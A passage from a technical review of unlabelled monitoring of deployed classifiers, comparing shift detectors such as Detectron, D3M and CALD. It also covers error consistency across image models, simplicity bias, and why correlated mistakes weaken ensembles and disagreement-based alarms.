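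| Satellite images, 2016–18 | Half | 71.7% | 46.1% | 69.7% | 92.5% |

Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from single rows. Across all the shifts, the −log(1 − p) loss gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in every case when half of the images were altered. It also had the fewest failed bounds at every level of attack.

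The safer bounds are much looser. On the CIFAR-100, iWildCam and OfficeHome (household and office objects) shifts in this experiment, the −log(1 − p) loss gave a bound of 100% even without an attack, although the true errors were between 25% and 62%. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave bounds of 84% or more on these shifts.

On CIFAR-10.1, all three bounds were below the true error once half of the images had been altered. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption is plausible because nobody normally chooses the new data to make the classifier fail where the critic agrees with it, but an attacker chooses data for that purpose.

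## Detecting harmful shift in deployed models

For each new batch of inputs, the people who run a classifier must decide whether to do nothing, order an audit or retrain the model. A monitor helps them decide without labels. It should raise an alarm when a shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers the deployed model's accuracy, but not when a shift changes the inputs and leaves accuracy the same. The detection rate is the share of harmfully shifted batches that cause an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other batches that cause one.

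### Why changed inputs are a poor reason for an alarm

Many monitors use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. The usual baseline is a 2019 study by Rabanser and colleagues. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, it showed that a classifier's output probabilities work well as a summary of each input. The method, black-box shift detection, compares the distribution of each label's probability on familiar and new data. With about 200 new inputs, it reliably detected artificial changes to images, such as cropping and rotation.

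Such a test responds to any change, whatever its effect on accuracy. Suppose patients over 60 make up 30% of a clinic's familiar patients and 32% of its new ones, and the classifier is 90% accurate for both age groups, so its overall accuracy stays at 90%. With 100 patients in each sample, a test will rarely detect the difference. With 10,000 in each, the difference is about three standard errors, and the test will usually detect it. A monitor therefore reports more harmless changes as it collects more data.

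Engineers still monitor changes in a model's inputs because the labels needed to measure its accuracy arrive late. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the examples of fraud, which may come to light only after an investigation, and loan default, which takes months. They describe teams that use input changes as a stand-in for accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated. A fault that blanks a whole group of columns might do much less damage than a short delay in updating one column.

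### How Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues built a test, Detectron, that measures how easily a critic can learn to disagree with the deployed classifier. It adapts the search for disagreeing rules in PQ-learning to neural networks and decision trees. If the classifier's training prepared it for the new inputs, a critic that has learned the same task should struggle to disagree there without losing accuracy on familiar data. The test works as follows:

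1. Collect a batch of N new, unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a critic of the same type as the deployed classifier. Its loss rewards correct labels on the training data and, with a weight of 1/(N + 1), disagreement with the classifier on the batch.
3. Stop early if the critic's performance on familiar validation data falls by more than 5%.
4. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagrees and train another critic on the rest, up to a total of five. The batch's disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which any critic differs from the classifier.
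5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 batches of N familiar inputs that played no part in training.
6. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than that of 95% of the familiar batches.

The small weight in step 2 makes fitting the training data a higher priority than disagreeing on the batch. The reward for disagreeing on the whole batch is N/(N + 1), which is less than the reward for one more correct training label.

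Step 5 is necessary because a flexible critic can eventually learn to disagree on anything. In a test with batches of 100 images, the gap between disagreement on new images and on familiar ones peaked after about 50 training updates. With much more training, the critics disagreed on nearly all images of both kinds. Disagreement on 24 of 50 new inputs therefore can't be interpreted alone, but it is a reason for an alarm if critics disagree on at most 15 of 50 inputs in 95 of the 100 familiar batches.

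When the new batch comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones, its disagreement rate follows the same distribution as theirs, so the probability of a false alarm is about 5%. This limit doesn't cover harmless shifts, for which there is only the informal argument that a critic should struggle to disagree.

Ginsberg and colleagues proved that the test detects real shifts when it trains the critic on part of the new batch and measures disagreement on the rest. With only 20 inputs, this split could leave ten for measurement, so Detectron uses the whole batch for both steps. It does the same with the familiar batches.

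A variant averages the probabilities that the classifier and its critics predict for each input, computes the entropy of that average, and tests whether the entropies in the new batch differ from those of familiar inputs.

### Detection rates on small batches

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that lower accuracy. The first is from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and the second is to a new hospital in Camelyon17. The third uses heart-disease records with features such as age and blood pressure. The classifier is trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

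The competing tests include black-box shift detection and ordinary deep ensembles. The classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell old inputs from new ones. Deep-kernel MMD compares the old and new samples with a learned measure of similarity, and H-divergence compares how well models can fit each sample and a mixture of both. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the training classes.

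Each cell gives the detection rate in percent for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, measured on 100 batches at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A test that guessed at random would have a detection rate of about 5%.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
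| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| H-divergence | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 | 15 / 26 / 37 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
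| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

The benefit of training models to disagree is clearest on the tissue samples. With 50 samples from the new hospital, Detectron's critics detected the shift 96% of the time, compared with 13% for disagreement within an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10.1 the ordinary ensemble did nearly as well as the critics, so the benefit depends on the shift. Ten inputs are often too few for any of these tests. Even Detectron missed the shift to CIFAR-10.1 in more than 60% of batches of that size.

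Detectron's advantage shrinks as batches grow. On the heart-disease data, the classifier two-sample test matched Detectron at 40 patients, and several other tests matched it at 100. Deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence had previously been shown to work only on samples of 200 or more.

Disagreement was also a sign of mistakes. On both familiar and new CIFAR images, the classifier was more accurate where all the critics agreed with it, and its accuracy on those images rose as the number of critics grew.

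These three experiments tested only harmful shifts, so they do not show whether Detectron ignores changes that leave accuracy intact. Ginsberg and colleagues describe it as highly sensitive to distinctive features of the data. In one test, it quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities was given other faces. They warn that if a hospital responds to such an alarm by not deploying a model, its patients may get worse care than patients elsewhere. They therefore argue that the test is no substitute for more diverse training data.

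### The heart-disease experiment with a corrected loss

The flaw in Detectron's disagreement loss, described in the previous section, appears only with more than two labels. The tissue and heart-disease tasks above have two labels each, so the flaw could have affected only the CIFAR-10.1 results.

To compare the losses, Marchant and colleagues reran the heart-disease test with the dataset's original five labels, which range from no disease to the most severe disease. They trained decision-tree critics and repeated each experiment 500 times. The AUROC here measures how well the scores separate shifted batches from familiar ones.

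| Patients in the batch | AUROC, original loss | AUROC, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap at any batch size. The gain matters most for small batches, since both losses work almost perfectly with 50 patients. The comparison used a single dataset with a harmful shift, so it does not measure false alarms over harmless changes.

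### D3M: monitoring without the training data

Detectron needs the training data for as long as the model is in use, and it trains new critics for every batch. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose, and a small device may lack the computing power. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which does all of its training before deployment. It has three stages:

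1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each label's score instead of a single score. The network predicts the label with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a batch of familiar inputs from held-out data. For each input, draw a set of scores from the last layer's distributions, convert them to probabilities, and draw a label from those. Record the share of inputs whose drawn label differs from the network's prediction. Do this 5,000 times and keep the highest share. Repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 familiar batches.
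3. **Deploy.** Compute the same highest share for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the calibration values, or another chosen percentage.

D3M replaces Detectron's critics with random draws of the network's final layer. These draws alone produce too little variety, because most give the same label as the network's prediction. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also draw each label at random from the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, so D3M's disagreement includes the network's ordinary uncertainty. Even if every draw of the final layer gives a scan a 70% chance of showing a tumour, 30% of the drawn labels differ from the network's prediction. This is not necessarily a fault in a monitor, because the network is also less accurate on batches with more ambiguous scans.

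### What D3M's guarantees cover

The guarantees apply to an idealised D3M that searches every classifier whose error on familiar data is no higher than that of the deployed one. They assume that there are two labels and that the labelling rule stays the same, which rules out concept shift. The real D3M samples classifiers instead of searching them all, and may draw some with higher error on familiar data than the deployed one.

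Suppose that no classifier in this set disagrees with the deployed one more often on new data than on familiar data. Then, for a chosen false-alarm rate α,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × O(exp(d − n × ε₀²)),

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model class and ε₀ is a safety margin for estimating error from a finite sample. The extra term shrinks quickly as the training set grows, and the limit holds for any number of new inputs.

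This guarantee defines harm as disagreement, which is broader than a loss of accuracy. In the painkiller trial from earlier, suppose the deployed cutoff of 3.5 mg is correct and new patients take 3 to 4 mg. The deployed rule makes no mistakes, but other cutoffs that fit the trial disagree with it on up to half of these patients, so the idealised monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is reasonable because the trial gave no evidence about these doses. Nguyen and colleagues note that with a very flexible class of models, most shifts count as harmful by this definition.

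They also state that more disagreement implies lower accuracy if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's error on familiar data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can change. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. Lower accuracy does imply more disagreement when the true rule belongs to the class, because the true rule then disagrees with the classifier more often on the new data.

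The detection guarantee depends on whether the highest disagreement on new data exceeds the highest on familiar data. If it does, detection becomes nearly certain as the batch and the training set grow, and it requires fewer inputs when the rise is large and the classifier is accurate. If it doesn't, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate no matter how much data arrives.

A mediocre classifier can cause this failure. If it is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, another classifier with the same error rate can disagree with it on up to 20% of them. A third classifier might disagree with the first on only 2% of familiar inputs but 15% of new ones. Despite this rise, 15% is below the 20% maximum for familiar inputs, so it triggers no alarm.

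### D3M's results and its noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three shifts as Detectron. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the detection rate, in percent, over ten training runs.

| Inputs in the batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 ± 19 | 40 ± 10 | 89 ± 20 |
| 20 | 25 ± 28 | 45 ± 10 | 93 ± 5 |
| 50 | 69 ± 33 | 74 ± 12 | 99 ± 2 |
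| 100 | 93 ± 10 | 91 ± 11 | 100 |
| 200 | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 100 |

These rates look close to those of Detectron's disagreement version, but the comparison gives D3M an advantage. D3M ran with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, while the paper's figures for its rivals match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated training until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10% on familiar data, and left out the rest. A hospital could do the same, because measuring false alarms requires only familiar data. But Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate, which requires examples of the shift, and a hospital would not have those in advance.

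Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results vary more from run to run than those of competing methods and that it is sensitive to its settings. With 20 heart patients, the standard deviation of its detection rate is larger than the average. They suspect that the random draws cause this variation.

Ties may add to the problem in small batches. With ten inputs, a disagreement rate can take only eleven values. If each familiar input has a 10% chance of a differing label, the highest of 5,000 rates is 50% for about half the batches and 60% for nearly all the others. The threshold for the top 10% is then 60%, and a rule that raises an alarm at 60% or above would flag about half the familiar batches.

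The health-care test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, to predict death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. This is direct evidence that D3M can ignore a real change in the data that does little harm to performance.

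In another test, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger patients. Performance fell sharply when the share was large. All the methods detected this shift, so the test does not show an advantage for D3M.

### Harmful shift in tabular foundation models

Developers train a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, once on millions of synthetic tables. A user then supplies labelled rows from a new table along with the rows to classify, and the model classifies them in a single pass without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that Detectron and D3M do not suit such models because both need a classifier fitted to one task. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains only the model's final layers to make the model label a small set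 of familiar rows (the anchor) correctly and disagree with its earlier predictions on a batch of other rows.

CALD measures how much learning to disagree interferes with labelling the anchor. The anchor loss stays high on familiar rows, where the two goals conflict, and falls on unfamiliar rows, where they hardly do. CALD records the loss for 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch is in the lowest 5% of those recorded.

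The evaluation covers seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones, meaning that accuracy fell by less than five points or rose. It compares CALD with 15 other detectors on batches of 128 rows. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for each shift.

| Detector | Detection rate, seven harmful shifts | False-alarm rate, seven harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-kernel MMD | 94% | 83% |
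| H-divergence | 89% | 91% |
| Black-box shift detection | 88% | 53% |
| Entropy of the predictions | 96% | 58% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The two detectors with the most false alarms, deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence, test for any change in distribution. On census records where the model was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift, 12 of the 15 competing detectors raised an alarm on nearly every batch, while CALD raised none.

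CALD on TabICL balances detection and false alarms better than the other detectors in the table, but it raised an alarm on 43% of harmless batches. It flagged every batch of bank-marketing records, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The entropy of the model's predictions detected harmful shifts just as well but raised more false alarms, and CALD on TabPFN was worse than entropy at detecting harmful shifts.

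Nguyen and colleagues explain why some false alarms are unavoidable. A classifier's accuracy changes only when the inputs it gets wrong become more or less common. A monitor without labels cannot identify those inputs, so it also responds to changes among the inputs the classifier gets right. In a simulation, a small harmless shift in the inputs rarely caused an alarm, but larger harmless shifts did.

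With 50 calibration batches, CALD also limits the false alarm rate on batches with no shift to 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This limit holds only if the settings are fixed in advance and are the same for every batch. The figures in the table do not meet that condition, because the learning rate for each dataset was tuned using known shifted data. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed learning rate gives similar average detection.

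These results do not allow a direct ranking of the three disagreement monitors, because Detectron and D3M are not among the 15 detectors. The three papers also share an author, so an independent comparison on harmless shifts would be useful.

### Monitoring in practice

Detectron, D3M and CALD have been tested only on benchmarks and stored data. Even the hospital results are retrospective, so they do not show how often staff would have acted on an alarm or whether patients would have benefited. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital could log D3M's alarms for a governance committee, which would then choose between a closer audit, retraining and running the model without acting on its predictions. They leave the batch size to the user. Small batches give earlier warnings, but more of the alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore alarms altogether.

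A shift in a deployed system may also come from a fault in the data pipeline. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If a database error records zero activity for half of the customers, the model treats active listeners like people who have stopped listening. This amounts to a concept shift, because the same recorded inputs now correspond to different labels, even though the customers have not changed.

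In the test, a standard method that assumes a fixed link between recorded inputs and labels estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, to within 0.01 when customers really did become less active. After the database error, its estimate was off by 0.16, worse than assuming no change at all, which was off by 0.09.

Disagreement monitors rely on the same assumption. The training data already contain customers with no activity, most of whom did cancel. Critics that fit those data could therefore all predict that the misrecorded customers will cancel, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

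## How often independently trained models make the same mistakes, and why

Every method described so far works less well when models err on the same inputs. Researchers with labelled data can count how often this happens, and they have found that separately trained image classifiers err together far more often than they would by chance.

### Error consistency

Two accurate models are both right on most inputs even if they have nothing else in common, so the raw overlap between their results says little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a score called error consistency. For two models with accuracies p1 and p2, they calculate it as follows:

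1. Measure the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong.
2. Calculate the overlap that independent models would have, which is p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2).
3. Subtract the second number from the first and divide by one minus the second.

If two models with 90% accuracy erred independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of inputs. If they instead match in this way on 94%, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Error consistency is 0 when models err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same inputs. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

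Calculating the score requires correct labels, so a developer can measure it before deployment but not on unlabelled new data. It also counts two different wrong answers as a match, so models can score highly without giving the same wrong answers. If the models differ in accuracy, the score can't reach 1. For example, a 90% accurate model and an 80% accurate model can be both right or both wrong on at most 90% of inputs, against 74% expected by chance, which limits their score to 0.62.

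### Measurements on image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people. They used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three, the networks were more consistent with one another than the people were. The highest consistency score, 0.79, was for two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

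On images whose shape and texture conflict, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average, but a ResNet-50 and a person scored only 0.07. A person checking a network's answers on such images therefore gives a nearly independent second opinion, unlike another network.

Earlier, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) had measured how often 66 ImageNet models made the same mistakes on ordinary test images. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. These averages imply an error consistency of about 0.6. All 66 models were wrong on the same 4.7% of images. If the models erred independently, each with the average accuracy of 75.6%, the chance of all 66 being wrong on a given image would be below 10⁻⁴⁰.

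They also examined 20 networks from an automated search for good designs on CIFAR-10. These networks had an average accuracy of 96.8% and matched on 97.5% of images. They matched much more often than the ImageNet networks, but their error consistency was again about 0.6 because networks this accurate would match on 93.8% of images by chance.

The overlap shrinks when the training methods differ enough. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of models of similar ImageNet accuracy. The table shows some of the results. The error consistency is calculated from the published figures, taking the ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.2%. The last column gives the accuracy of the two models combined.

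| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Second model | Its accuracy | Images only one model gets right | Error consistency | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16, a transformer | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| Architecture and a larger labelled training set | ViT-S/16, a transformer | 77.9% | 12.5% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
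| Training objective | SimCLR, which learns features without labels | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| Data and objective | CLIP, small version | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| Data and objective | ALIGN, trained like CLIP on images and text | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Even ALIGN, the most different model in the table, shares many mistakes with the ResNet-50. The two models are wrong on the same images about 13% of the time, compared with the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

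Models trained differently also specialised in different classes. The small CLIP did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on classes from nature. Because of this, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues could raise a model's accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7% by combining it only with models that scored 77.4% or less. This limits Mania and Sra's finding, from models with more similar training, that a less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong.

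### A shared order of learning

Networks also make similar mistakes during training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and, after each epoch, recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly. Within a few epochs, nearly all the copies were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on the rest. As training continued, the copies learned the remaining images in much the same order.

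To compare architectures, researchers scored each image by how early the networks learned it. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

The shared order disappeared when the labels were random and on some artificial datasets, including one of striped patches. It was much weaker outside neural networks. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. The shared order therefore seems to come from combining neural networks with natural data. A developer who wants different mistakes could add another type of model, but AdaBoost was much less accurate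 than the networks.

Recent work on pretrained models suggests that disagreement also depends on the input. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the internal representations of three differently trained image models, including CLIP. For each image, they found the 50 most similar ImageNet training images according to each model. They defined the models' agreement on the image as the average share of these neighbours that one model had in common with each of the others.

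They then trained a small network to predict this agreement from one model's representation of the image alone. The correlation between predicted and measured agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 across six choices of that model, so the prediction accounts for roughly half of the variation or a little more. Because one model's representation can predict disagreement, the disagreement is not mostly due to chance differences between training runs.

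This could reduce the computation needed to measure disagreement, because only one model has to run on each new input. But Ma and colleagues measured how models arrange images, not which labels they predict. Two models can place a picture of a dog among different neighbours and both label it a dog, or place it among the same neighbours and both mislabel it.

### The same problem in ordinary software

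Software engineers had encountered correlated failures long before. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method is most useful if the versions also fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test inputs. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

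Programs that share no code can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs fail only on a hard 1% of inputs, and each fails on 1% of those, independently of the other. Each then fails on one input in 10,000. Both fail on one input in a million, rather than the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

Classifiers can find the same inputs hard, but the reason matters. Some images have ambiguous or wrong labels, and others are hard only for models trained in a particular way.

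### Ambiguous and mislabelled inputs

Models can appear to share an error when the label is wrong. If a photograph of a heron is labeled "crane", every good model will call it a heron and be marked wrong. An ambiguous photograph, such as one showing two objects when the label names only one, can have a similar effect.

Mania and colleagues did not explain why all 66 models failed on 4.7% of the images, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much wrong labels could contribute to the overlap. If all of those images were mislabeled and the models erred independently on the rest, two models with average accuracy would match on 69% of images, compared with 63% for fully independent models. The observed overlap was 85%, so these images would explain only about a quarter of the excess over independence.

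The comparison with people also suggests that ambiguity is not the main cause. If the networks failed together mostly because the pictures were unclear, people should have struggled with the same ones. People's errors partly overlapped with each other's, but on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, they barely overlapped with the networks' errors.

### Shared training data

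Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into random parts and trained a group of networks on each. The groups learned the images in a shared test set in almost the same order, so networks can share mistakes even when trained on different examples from the same distribution.

Training models on the same examples makes their mistakes overlap somewhat more. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on the same images disagreed less often than networks trained on different ones, though their error rates were about the same.

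In the table of ImageNet models, a larger change in the data seems to matter more, but the table does not isolate this effect because CLIP and ALIGN differ from the ResNet-50 in both their data and their training objective. SimCLR, which changes only the objective, still had an error consistency of 0.65, as did the transformer with a larger labelled training set.

A second version of ALIGN gives clearer evidence. The version in the table used no ImageNet labels. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested ALIGN with a final layer fitted to those labels, its accuracy rose to 84.7% and its error consistency with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The score rose even though the wider accuracy gap between the two models lowered the maximum possible error consistency from 0.98 to 0.73, which should have made a high score harder to reach. Learning from the same labels therefore seems to have made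 the two models' mistakes more alike.

### Shared pre-training

Models that start from one pretrained network share its features, so they may make the same mistakes. The evidence is mixed. Fine-tuned copies of BiT disagreed less, relative to their error rate, than ResNet-50 copies trained from scratch. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests, pretrained networks often had a smaller gap between disagreement and error than networks trained from scratch.

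More recent experiments by Hepburn and colleagues suggest how starting from the same weights could lead models to make the same mistakes. They trained two copies of a network, with identical starting weights, on different halves of the data. With small batches of 32 images, the copies usually ended up in different basins of the loss landscape. Larger batches or lower learning rates tended to keep them in the same basin, and models in the same basin share mistakes more often than models in different basins.

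Developers often fine-tune with low learning rates, which could keep copies of a pretrained model close together in the same way. The evidence is indirect, because Hepburn and colleagues started from random weights. A direct test would compare copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint with copies fine-tuned from several checkpoints pretrained on the same data.

### A shared preference for simple features

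Networks can also share mistakes because the usual training method leads them to the same features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. The boundary needs one piece if one class has only low values of the feature and the other has only high values, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

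In one of their datasets, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a CIFAR-10 photograph at the bottom. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half at random among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs barely changed it, which showed that the networks had learned only the digits.

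Shah and colleagues found that, on some artificial datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex features predicted the label better. They also proved that networks with one hidden layer favor the simplest feature on a simplified dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) studied such networks using a more rigorous definition of this bias.

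Ordinary variation between training runs does not remove the preference for simple features. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made images from four blocks, each of which predicted the label: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained 32 networks at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several popular methods for improving generalisation. Every network used only the digit. When the digit was uninformative, none did better than chance, although the same type of network could learn to predict the label from any one of the other blocks alone.

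The preference can also determine which wrong answer a network gives. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023), a network was trained on photographs paired with digits, where the photograph alone determined the label. The digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats. When tested on photographs of dogs paired with the digit 1, the network labeled them cats 99% of the time. It had used the digit to narrow the choice to car or cat, and then the photograph to choose between them. Other networks that learned the same two steps would give the same wrong answer.

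All of these datasets are artificial, and Du warns that such an extreme pattern may be hard to find in practice. The evidence from natural images is weaker. Hacohen and colleagues removed the nonlinear parts of a network, so it could draw only straight boundaries, and compared it with the original on photographs of small mammals. The original first learned roughly the images that the linear version could learn, then harder ones. A preference for simple features would produce this order, but the experiment does not show how much of the overlap between ImageNet models comes from that preference.

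### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Shared mistakes limit what an ensemble gains from each extra member. Suppose M models each predict a number, their errors all have variance v, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged prediction is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

variance of the average = v × [1 + (M − 1) × ρ] / M.

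Independent models would give v / M, so the correlated ensemble does as well as M / [1 + (M − 1) × ρ] independent models. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding members can never make the ensemble do better than 1/ρ independent models, which is 2 in this case.

If two classifiers have the same accuracy, their error consistency equals the correlation between their errors, where each input is coded as 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The scores in the ImageNet table can therefore be used as rough estimates of ρ, though the formula applies to averages of numbers, not to votes for labels.

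| Correlation between errors | Example | Independent models that ten members are worth | Limit for any number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent models | 10 | None |
| 0.37 | ResNet-50 and ALIGN | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | The example above | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | Typical pair of ImageNet models | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | ResNet-50 copies with different seeds | 1.3 | 1.3 |

By the same formula, one ResNet-50 and ALIGN are worth about 1.5 independent models, which is more than ten copies of ResNet-50 are worth. Adding ALIGN also cut the ResNet-50's error by 7 points, compared with 3.5 points from averaging ten networks with different seeds in the ImageNet experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

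Correlation also reduces the value of disagreement as a warning. If two models for a two-label task both have error rate e, then

disagreement = 2e × (1 − e) × (1 − ρ).

Suppose two models each have a 10% error rate on familiar data, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. They would disagree on 10.8% of inputs. If a shift raises the error rate to 30% and the correlation to 0.8, they would disagree on only 8.4%. An engineer who watched only the disagreement rate would conclude that the new data were slightly easier.

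## When every model has learned the same wrong rule

As the correlation between models' errors approaches 1, disagreement disappears, however often the models are wrong. It disappears completely on inputs that meet three conditions:

1. Every model uses the same shortcut.
2. The shortcut still leads to a confident answer.
3. That answer is wrong.

Suppose five classifiers give the same confident answer to every new input, and that answer is wrong 40% of the time. The classifiers never disagree, so an engineer who estimates error from disagreement gets 0%. The lower bound from the first section still holds, but it guarantees only that the average error is at least 0%. Adding a hundred classifiers that learned the same wrong rule would not change the estimate or the error.

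Disagreement returns if some models use a different rule. If one classifier in ten follows a sound rule, it differs from the other nine wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On those inputs, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, a rate of 20%, while the average error is 90%. That much disagreement is enough to raise an alarm, but there may be no such classifier. In Teney and colleagues' experiment with four-part images, all 160 networks relied on the digit.

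### Coloured digits and four kinds of new input

Suppose several networks are trained to sort digits into three groups, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and that in the training images the first group is always red, the second green and the third blue. Colour and shape both predict the group perfectly, but colour is easier to learn, so assume that every network classifies by colour. The table shows how much disagreement to expect on four kinds of new image.

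| New image | What training taught the networks about it | Expected disagreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour missing: a white 5 | Nothing, since every training image had a colour | Often high, but not always | Measured |
| Colour contradicts shape: a red 8 | Red means 1 to 3 | Close to zero, with nearly every answer wrong | Reasoning, with some indirect measurements |
| Unseen colour: an orange 5 | Nothing about orange, but a lot about red and green | High if the colour lies near a boundary between learned colours, low otherwise | Reasoning, with a related measurement |
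| Changed labels: a green 5 that now belongs to another group | Green means 4 to 6 | The same as before | Follows from the definition of disagreement |

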